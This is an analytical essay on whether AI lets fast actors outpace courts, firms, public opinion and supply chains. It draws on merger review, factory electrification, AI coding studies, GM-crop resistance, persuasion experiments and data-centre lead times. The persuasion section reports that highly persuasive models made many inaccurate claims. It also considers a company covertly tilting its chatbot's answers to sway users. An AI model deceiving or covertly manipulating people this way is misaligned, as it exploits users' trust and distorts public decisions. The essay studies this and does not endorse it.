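A legislature can also impose the freeze in advance, without anyone having to ask a judge. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor in 1957 and kept it through 17 years of litigation before giving it up. In 1976 Congress required companies planning large mergers to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate or sue. The length of the wait doesn't depend on how quickly the companies planned the merger.

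Requiring review before companies can merge is the strongest reply to the argument that an actor can move faster than the law, but advance review only works for actions that lawmakers foresaw and can define. Merging companies also need banks, lawyers and shareholders to complete the deal, and most of them will refuse to break the rule. No such rule applied when a government closed one of its own agencies in 2025. Judges and legislators can still respond quickly to an obvious emergency, as South Korea's parliament did in December 2024 when it voted against martial law within three hours of its declaration.

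### What would settle the dispute

Federal courts assign most cases to judges at random, and some judges grant interim orders more readily than others. Researchers could take several hundred lawsuits against government actions, group them by how readily the judge grants such orders, and compare how much of each action was still in effect two years later. If many more actions had been reversed in the cases before judges who grant orders readily, even though challengers eventually won about as often in both groups, then interim orders would be what makes legal limits on government effective. If the two groups looked the same, interim orders would matter less than the cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest, perhaps because appeals courts suspend so many of them.

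The same researchers could test whether AI is changing this by estimating what share of each action was complete when the first court order arrived. USAID's programmes, for example, were still mostly intact on 7 February 2025 but mostly cancelled by 10 March. If the typical share rose each year while courts took as long as before to issue their first orders, actors would be getting faster relative to the courts. Researchers could also compare the workloads of judges who restrict AI-written filings with those of judges who don't, although the strictest judges may be the ones who already had the most trouble with such filings. The most useful figure would be the number of days from a request for an emergency order to a decision. If that stays at a few days while filings grow, judges are preserving their ability to intervene quickly, which is the power fast actors have most reason to fear.

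## Corporations: whether AI shortens the reorganisation of firms

A company can reorganise its work without waiting for a court or a legislature, but doing so often takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI, and Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay offer the electrification of factories as a historical analogy. People who expect faster change can answer that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help plan, write and test the changes that its use requires. The two sides disagree about whether every new technology faces a long organisational delay, or only technologies that cannot help companies adopt them.

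### The motor and the factory

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of such a delay. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp and first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, according to David (1990).

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory system that had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

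Early users of electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor saved little because fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. Even the better systems that followed typically cut coal use by only 20% to 25%, which lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

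In those systems, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a factory could run one department and switch off the rest. Later, manufacturers put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then place machines in the order the work required, use overhead cranes anywhere in the plant and put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry the shafts. A professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 said that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but it was clearly much larger than any saving on coal.

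| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

### How much of the delay good advice could have removed

Devine reports that by 1904 most observers already expected individual motors to drive nearly all large tools eventually. That was 21 years after electricity first drove factory machinery and 25 years before its share neared 80%. If an AI adviser had found the best layout in 1883, and everything after 1904 had still taken as long as it did, the transition would have taken 25 years instead of 46. The estimate is crude because the two periods overlapped and many factory owners knew less than the leading engineers. But it suggests that ignorance explains only part of the delay.

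*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow adoption of electric power before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose each product made in an old factory costs $80 in wages, materials and power, and the building is already paid for. A new electric factory would lower that cost to $65 but add $20 per product for construction, for a total of $85. The owner sensibly keeps the old factory until it wears out. AI could bring the change forward by making the new factory cheaper to plan. If planning accounted for $6 of the $20 and AI did it for free, the total would fall to $79, making replacement slightly cheaper than keeping the old factory.

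Two other causes lay outside the factory. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914, partly because political changes let utilities escape town regulation and build regional networks. Then the end of mass immigration from Europe raised wages, which gave manufacturers more reason to save labour. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. With excellent advice, a factory owner in 1905 could have rearranged the machines but could not have brought about cheap regional power.

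AI should therefore shorten the delay most where firms can discard their old equipment cheaply and don't need new infrastructure. Software looks like the best case, although old software can be hard to replace too.

### What the 45-year average measures

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. This lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats the intensity of use after arrival as a separate quantity. Electric drive arrived in American factories in 1883, the year after Edison began selling power, and the long delay came after its arrival. Chatbots also reached most of the world soon after their release, so AI has already avoided most of the delay that the 45-year figure describes,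 and the figure gives little support to forecasts that AI will take decades to transform society.

The lag has also been getting shorter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, put the average at 47 years. Foresight Institute's *More on the “is technological change accelerating front, from Ars Technica* reports that version's finding that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. At that rate, a 47-year lag would reach zero in about 109 years, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor forecast for any one technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, which adds newer digital and energy technologies, estimates an average of 41 years.

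Differences in how much countries use a technology have also narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, according to *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito. None of these figures measures how soon a firm that already has a technology reorganises around it.

AI researchers expect a long delay between capability and full use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The gap between the two dates was 69 years, down from 104 a year earlier. Because the estimates changed so much in one year, they are weak evidence for any particular delay.

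### From writing code to releasing it

Software developers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

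A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared project, usually after somebody has reviewed them. A release is a version packaged for users. The increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were:

| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | About 1,630% |
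| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column also includes agents that work alone, except for releases, which those agents cannot make.

Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, but pull requests by only 11% and releases by about the same. With agents, pull requests rose by 65% but releases by only 20%. The main obstacle after coding therefore moved from assembling a pull request to releasing approved changes. The release figures are imprecise, but the much larger jump in pull requests is clear.

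Demirer and colleagues think the gap between coding and releases may narrow as AI takes over later stages. Using the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is well below 1, so neither can easily replace the other. At the middle stages, agents did better than this estimate predicts, presumably because they also do some of the work there. Thirty weeks may also be too short for a team to change how it releases software. The results show a bottleneck half a year after adoption, but not how long it lasts.

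Another bottleneck appears after software is released. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the marketplaces studied. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them, and the data do not show which.

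The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps did not even serve people with unusual needs. This conclusion is too strong, because if the number of new apps grows by more than half, the number reaching ten ratings rises even when their share falls from 21% to 14%. The data also exclude software that firms write for internal use, where a reorganisation might show up first.

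### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one such firm from the inside. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers, 564 of whom were active long enough to include in the estimates.

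Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Output changed very little when the order came, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

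People could not review the changes as quickly as AI helped write them. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and because the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many as before received no human review. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

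This is good evidence that a willing company can reorganise quickly. The company rebuilt an important process within ten months, without needing outside consent. But it did so mostly by removing people from a step, and whether that was wise depends on what the human reviewers used to catch. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that obvious errors did not become more common, but security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain could still have increased.

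The effect of AI also varied with the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. Old code resembles an old factory in this respect, but the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, so their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

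Other organisations also do less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who contributed the code. Among the heaviest users, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

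### Users, revenue and profit

AI tools have spread very fast by some measures. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of software developers said they use AI daily. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6bn in 2024 to over $20bn in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40bn in August 2026.

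Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, but it can grow much faster than their output and so greatly exaggerate how much their work has changed. At the company that wanted to double its output, monthly spending on one AI tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

A more impressive example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its developers reportedly used AI to port 535,496 lines to another programming language in 11 days. Teams often put off such rewrites for years because of the cost, so this is evidence against the idea that old systems must remain in place. But porting suits AI unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, existing tests can check much of the result, and a small team can approve it. A hospital that replaces its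 records system has no comparable test of whether nurses will use the new one correctly.

Adoption among ordinary firms is slower. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about a decade to go from a quarter of factory power to half. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, whereas the electricity figures measure the share of power that was electric.

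McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1bn were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with firms adopting AI without reorganising their work around it, but profit is a poor measure of reorganisation because competition can pass savings on to customers. If every insurer halved its paperwork costs and cut its prices by the amount saved, profits would not change even if the work had changed completely.

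### New firms instead of reformed ones

Perhaps nobody needs to reform old companies. If a firm founded around AI offers lower prices or better products, it can take customers from slower rivals until they close. The old companies' delays would then mostly hurt themselves.

The factory example shows one limit to this. A newcomer with total costs of $85 cannot undercut an old firm that stays open as long as it earns $80. New firms drive out old ones only once their full costs, including buildings and equipment, fall below the old firms' running costs. This is easiest in work such as bookkeeping or translation, where wages are most of the cost, and hardest in industries with expensive plants.

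Even when replacement happens, it can be slow. Netflix was founded in 1997, and the video rental chain Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy 13 years later. Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995, yet online sales made up only about 16% of American retail in 2024.

Licences delay some newcomers without stopping them. Revolut, a British financial company, applied for a UK banking licence in 2021 and received one with restrictions in July 2024. In the meantime it gained millions of customers with payment services that did not require the licence. An AI firm could start with work that needs no licence, or buy a company that already has one, although regulators often have to approve the new owner. The delay is harder to avoid where the core service needs a licence, as surgery does.

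Trust takes time for a different reason. Customers often cannot judge an auditor's or a surgeon's work beforehand, so they rely on track records, and nobody can build a ten-year record in one year. A newcomer can offer guarantees or work under an established firm's name, but then it depends on an insurer or on the incumbent it was supposed to replace.

Customer inertia may be the most general barrier. If business customers sign five-year contracts that expire evenly over time, a newcomer that wins every renewal still needs five years to take the whole market. Many of these customers also have to change their own procedures to switch. A hospital that buys billing from an AI firm still has to retrain its clerks and connect its records, so some of the delay moves from the seller to the buyer. App stores show a milder version of the same problem. AI has made it much cheaper to launch an app,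 and many more people have done so, but total app use has not yet risen.

The replacement argument is strongest for cheap services that people can try without giving up what they have. The claim that new firms could replace most hospitals, banks or manufacturers within a few years would need far better evidence.

### Measuring reorganisation directly

A large company could test whether AI speeds up the reorganisation needed to use it. A chain with 200 similar branches could give all of them the same AI tools, but let AI plan and manage the reorganisation in half of them, chosen at random. It would then record how many months each branch took to serve customers at a lower cost with no more errors. If the AI-planned branches took six months and the others three years, electrification would be a poor guide to how long firms take to reorganise around AI. If both groups took about as long, the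 delay would probably come from things that planning cannot change, such as the time staff need to learn new work or the time left on existing contracts.

Researchers could repeat the software studies every year to see whether releases still rise by about a sixth as much as commits. If that fraction grew with each generation of tools, and the extra software attracted users, AI would be removing the later bottlenecks as well as the first one. If the next company that sets out to double its output needs only three months, instead of ten as before, firms are also learning from each other how to reorganise, which took factory owners decades.

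For whole economies, surveys should measure the share of work done with AI instead of the share of firms or people that have used it. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involve it. Statistical agencies could also separate productivity gains at firms founded since 2023 from those at older firms, and compare similar trades with and without licences. In the US, they could compare bookkeeping with auditing, because anyone can keep books but only licensed accountants can sign most audits. If new AI-based firms took a third of bookkeeping within five years but hardly any auditing, licences and trust would be the main barriers. If they took a third of both, licences and trust would do little to protect slow incumbents.

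## Public opinion: whether it can be moved, and how it pushes back

People who distrust a new product can refuse to buy it and vote against politicians who allow it. But a capable actor can try to change their minds, and AI systems have become very good at this in experiments. How much public opinion limits such an actor depends on whether one-on-one persuasion also works on a whole country, and whether governments act differently when opinion changes.

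### Europe's pause on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods from October 1998 until 2004. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later called this moratorium "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision by the member states to withhold approvals until they had agreed on stricter rules.

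Resistance to GM foods began in shops. Food scares, above all BSE ("mad cow disease"), had badly damaged trust in food safety authorities. The environmental group Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM foods in supermarkets, and in March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes a domino effect that reached Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco.

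Governments took up the cause within months. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would not agree to more approvals until the EU updated its rules on labelling and traceability, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission could then have approved products itself, but it took what Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* calls a "wait-and-see" attitude. Six countries also banned GM crops that the EU had already approved.

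The seed companies had money, scientists and the US government on their side. More than 25 products were stuck in EU review, according to the US trade representative's office. American industry groups estimated that the moratorium cost exporters about $300m a year, as CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports. The US, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO in 2003 and won in 2006. The panel found that the EU had offered no scientific or regulatory justification for the moratorium, but by then the EU had resumed approvals.

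Expertise probably helped so little because few of the people deciding had a reason to accept GM food. The first GM crops mostly made farming cheaper or easier, so shoppers saw almost no benefit. A supermarket could drop GM ingredients at little cost, but it risked losing customers if it kept them while its rivals did not. The companies developing the crops also stood to profit from approval, so they were poorly placed to persuade people that the food was safe.

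Public concern about GM crops later eased, but the crops did not return. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that the share of EU citizens worried about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, though part of the fall may not be real because the two surveys asked the question differently. By then only two EU countries grew a GM crop, on a small area. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* reports that only two GM crops ever gained approval for commercial growing. Nine countries effectively banned one, a Monsanto maize, and BASF withdrew the other, a potato, citing a lack of market acceptance.

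But public opposition never kept GM products out entirely. The EU has cleared more than 60 GM crops for import as food or feed, yet shops in most EU countries sell almost no food labelled as GM, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. Meat from animals fed imported GM soya needs no GM label. Opposition was effective where people could see the GM product and easily buy something else.

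### What AI can do in a conversation

Monsanto could not talk separately with every worried shopper in 1999, but a company with a chatbot could now try. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Across the conditions tested, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points.

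A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, although about 30% of those claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive settings. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. With extra training, a small open model became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so this ability will not be limited to a few large companies.

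People's choice of candidate is harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of this remained a month later. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, they reached double digits, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions about it. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature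 Asia, 2025).

Neither set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did so in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people and AI models argued by text for ten British policies:

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
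|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Eight paid hours of research; choice of issues | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
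| AI | 6 models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the coached debaters matched it, so AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The experiment may exaggerate that advantage a little, because it banned people from pasting in prepared answers and a real campaign would not.

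Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in AI as Normal Technology that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The policy experiments do not test this, because changing one's opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice and the new opinion may suit one's interests better.

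The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer. AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

This counts only weakly against the prediction, because the money was a small windfall and people who gave it to charity may have been doing what they wanted with it. A stricter test would offer participants a choice between £20 and £50 and have either an AI system or a trained negotiator argue for the £20. If the AI persuaded many more people than the negotiator did, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong.

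Even if they are right, an actor may rarely need people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. There was no comparison with human persuaders, and signing takes little effort. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the signatures it gained came from people who already did. An actor that needs a public show of support could therefore mobilise existing supporters without changing anyone's mind.

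### From one conversation to a country

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in paid research. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

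In a separate survey experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a country of 10 million voters. The number of extra supporters is

voters × share who have the conversation × effect that remains

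| | 0.9% of voters talk to the chatbot | Half of voters do |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 88,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Extra supporters immediately (13 points) | 11,400 | 650,000 |
| After a month (5 points) | 4,400 | 250,000 |
| After about ten months (1.9 points) | 1,700 | 95,000 |

The last row is only a guide, because it uses the 2026 follow-up result, which measured agreement on a scale rather than the share of supporters. In the first column, the campaign has won 0.04% of the electorate after a month, which would matter only in an extremely close vote. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.09%. In the second column, the same chatbot wins 2.5% of the electorate. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that studies of persuasion pay too little attention to how many people a message reaches.

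Cost estimates depend on similar assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimated that an extra vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real campaigns, while chatbots keep all of it. The experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements. At 14%, an extra vote would cost about $7 with advertisements, far less than with a chatbot.

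Hundreds of millions of people already talk to popular chatbots every week, so the companies that run them do not have to buy attention. A company that tilted its chatbot's answers could get much closer to the second column than any campaign could. It would have to avoid being caught, though, and anyone can question a chatbot and publish the answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI did not change how persuasive it was, but suspicion of its motives can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

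Repeated conversations might make up for fading effects. If 5 of every 13 points remain after each month and every new conversation adds 13, monthly conversations would eventually keep support between 8 and 21 points above its starting level. But the second conversation may add less than the first. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) examine whether the effects of partisan media accumulate over several exposures, which they note researchers have generally accepted.

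If opposing campaigns have equally good AI and reach the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. The experiments mostly measured one side speaking without a reply, which is rare in an election but common on obscure issues. A quiet campaign about an obscure regulation may therefore work better than one about a presidential candidate.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not materialised. Its absence so far is weak evidence about the future, because campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI for text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

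### From opinion to law

An actor that wins over the public still has to get a decision from the government. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun buyers, according to polls. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a proposal to expand the checks, but it needed 60 votes to pass. Voters may support a policy without caring enough to punish a senator who opposes it, so to affect policy, a conversation with a chatbot would have to change how much they care as well as what they think.

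People who want to stop a change need less support than people who want to make one. Five of the EU's fifteen governments were enough to halt GM approvals, and the supermarkets acted without any vote. If AI makes persuasion campaigns cheaper for everyone, it will probably help opponents of change more than supporters, because opponents need to win at only one step. The same tools could therefore make critics harder to beat, even for a capable actor, if that actor needs new laws.

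The actor could also try to persuade officials directly, because twenty legislators are much easier to reach than ten million voters. In the 2026 contest, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge seems to give only modest protection. But a legislator also has staff, party leaders and rival lobbyists who will argue the other side afterwards. None of these experiments tested persuasion on people in that position.

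### The backlash against AI

AI companies also face public resistance. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. People still use chatbots despite these worries, so these polls are a poor guide to demand for them.

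The opposition has had more effect on data centre construction. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64bn of American data centre projects that local opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18bn was blocked. It counted another $98bn over the next three months. These totals use the announced value of each project. Many of the delayed projects were probably also waiting for grid connections, so opposition did not cause all of the delay.

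Residents have used local governments and courts to stop data centre projects. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre, and the city of St. Charles, Missouri, halted new data centre applications for a year. That month a judge in Virginia voided the rezoning for a data centre complex of more than 2,000 acres because Prince William County had not given residents proper notice.

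As with GM food, the people who can refuse a data centre have little to gain from accepting it. A data centre can bring noise, water use and higher electricity bills to its neighbours, while most of its users live elsewhere. People who oppose one nearby can still use ChatGPT, just as shoppers who refused GM tomatoes could still buy other tomatoes. A developer might therefore do better by paying part of residents' electricity bills than by using a chatbot to persuade them.

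Counting the towns that refuse a project overstates how much refusals slow a company, because the company needs only one willing town. The Tucson developer continued its project on county land outside the city. A statewide moratorium would limit companies much more, because it would rule out every site in the state at once, but it would be harder to pass because some towns want the tax revenue.

Companies have tried to override state and local resistance at the national level. Several large technology companies supported a budget bill measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The next month, AI investors and executives launched a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100m. Monsanto's experience suggests that money alone will not be enough if voters see no benefit for themselves, but many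 voters already use and like AI companies' products, an advantage Monsanto lacked.

### Testing persuasion on real decisions

The experiments so far have measured only opinions, signatures and donations. Researchers could also measure council decisions by studying 200 towns whose councils will soon vote on a data centre. They would invite every resident of a randomly chosen half of the towns to discuss the project with an AI system that discloses its sponsor. They would then record how many residents accepted, what a random sample of all residents thought of the project on the day of the vote, and how each council voted.

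If hardly anyone accepted the invitation, attention would be the main limit. If opinion moved but the councils voted as before, the limit would be in turning opinion into policy. With 100 towns in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise in approvals from 50% to 70%, but not a much smaller one. In another group of towns, opponents should get the same AI, to show how much of the effect cancels out.

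The researchers should also return a year later, because a council can withdraw its support for a later phase of the project and residents can vote the council out. If approvals rose at first but councils in the AI towns then lost more elections or faced more lawsuits, persuasion would only have delayed the resistance.

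## Supply chains: how much of a lead time can be shortened

A town council can approve a data centre in one evening, but the developer may then wait years for a transformer. People who expect fast change think most of this wait is organisational, such as time spent in a queue, and that a capable actor could remove that part. Sceptics think more of it is physical work, such as winding copper, stacking steel and drying insulation.

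### A data centre's critical path

Suppose a developer plans a 100-megawatt data centre. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) puts construction at about two years and the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks (about 30 months). A grid connection takes about three years at a typical American site and seven in Northern Virginia. The other durations in the table are assumptions. If no step is shortened, the data centre opens after 40 months at the typical site and 88 months in Northern Virginia.

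| Step | Months | When it can start | Total if halved, typical site | Total if halved, Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 9 | Immediately | 40 | 88 |
| Grid connection | 36 or 84 | Immediately | 37 | 46 |
| Transformer | 30 | Immediately | 40 | 88 |
| Construction | 24 | After the permits | 40 | 88 |
| Chips | 12 | Any time in the first two years | 40 | 88 |
| Installation and testing | 4 | After everything else | 38 | 86 |
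| All six | | | 20 | 44 |

Construction can't start until the permits are issued, and the two steps together take 33 months. The waits for the grid connection, transformer and chips run in parallel with them. Halving the connection time saves 42 months in Northern Virginia but only three at the typical site, where the building then becomes the slowest part. If the developer also halved the construction time there, the transformer would be the slowest part, and the total would be 34 months.

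The order date matters as much as the lead time. A developer who waited for the permits before ordering the transformer would open after 43 months instead of 40. Pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that some firms therefore pay a premium for factory slots before they choose a site. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Early orders help the buyer, but they delay later buyers and do not speed up production.

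A developer can also replace the slowest step. Small gas turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, so a site in Northern Virginia that used them instead of the grid could open after 40 months.

### How much of the grid queue is real

Large projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid total 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Most will never be built, because developers apply at several sites and keep the best one. The speculative applications delay the serious ones. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to pay a study fee and show that they control their site.

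Some of the remaining wait depends on whether the customer demands uninterrupted power. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new customers cut their use during 0.25% of the year. A data centre with batteries or generators could do that. The estimate doesn't consider whether local lines could carry the power, and new lines are slow to build and can face local opposition.

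### What buyers are waiting for

| Item | Wait | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years on average, up to 4 for the largest | Factory slots, electrical steel, copper wire, custom designs |
| Large gas turbine | Over 5 years | Rotor forgings, heat-resistant blades |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over half a year to make; makers had sold most of their 2026 output by the end of 2025 | Three manufacturers, difficult stacking of chips |
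| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | Roughly 12 to 18 months | One manufacturer, one supplier of mirrors |
| Advanced chip plant | 3 to 4 years in the US | Skilled workers, installing and tuning machines |

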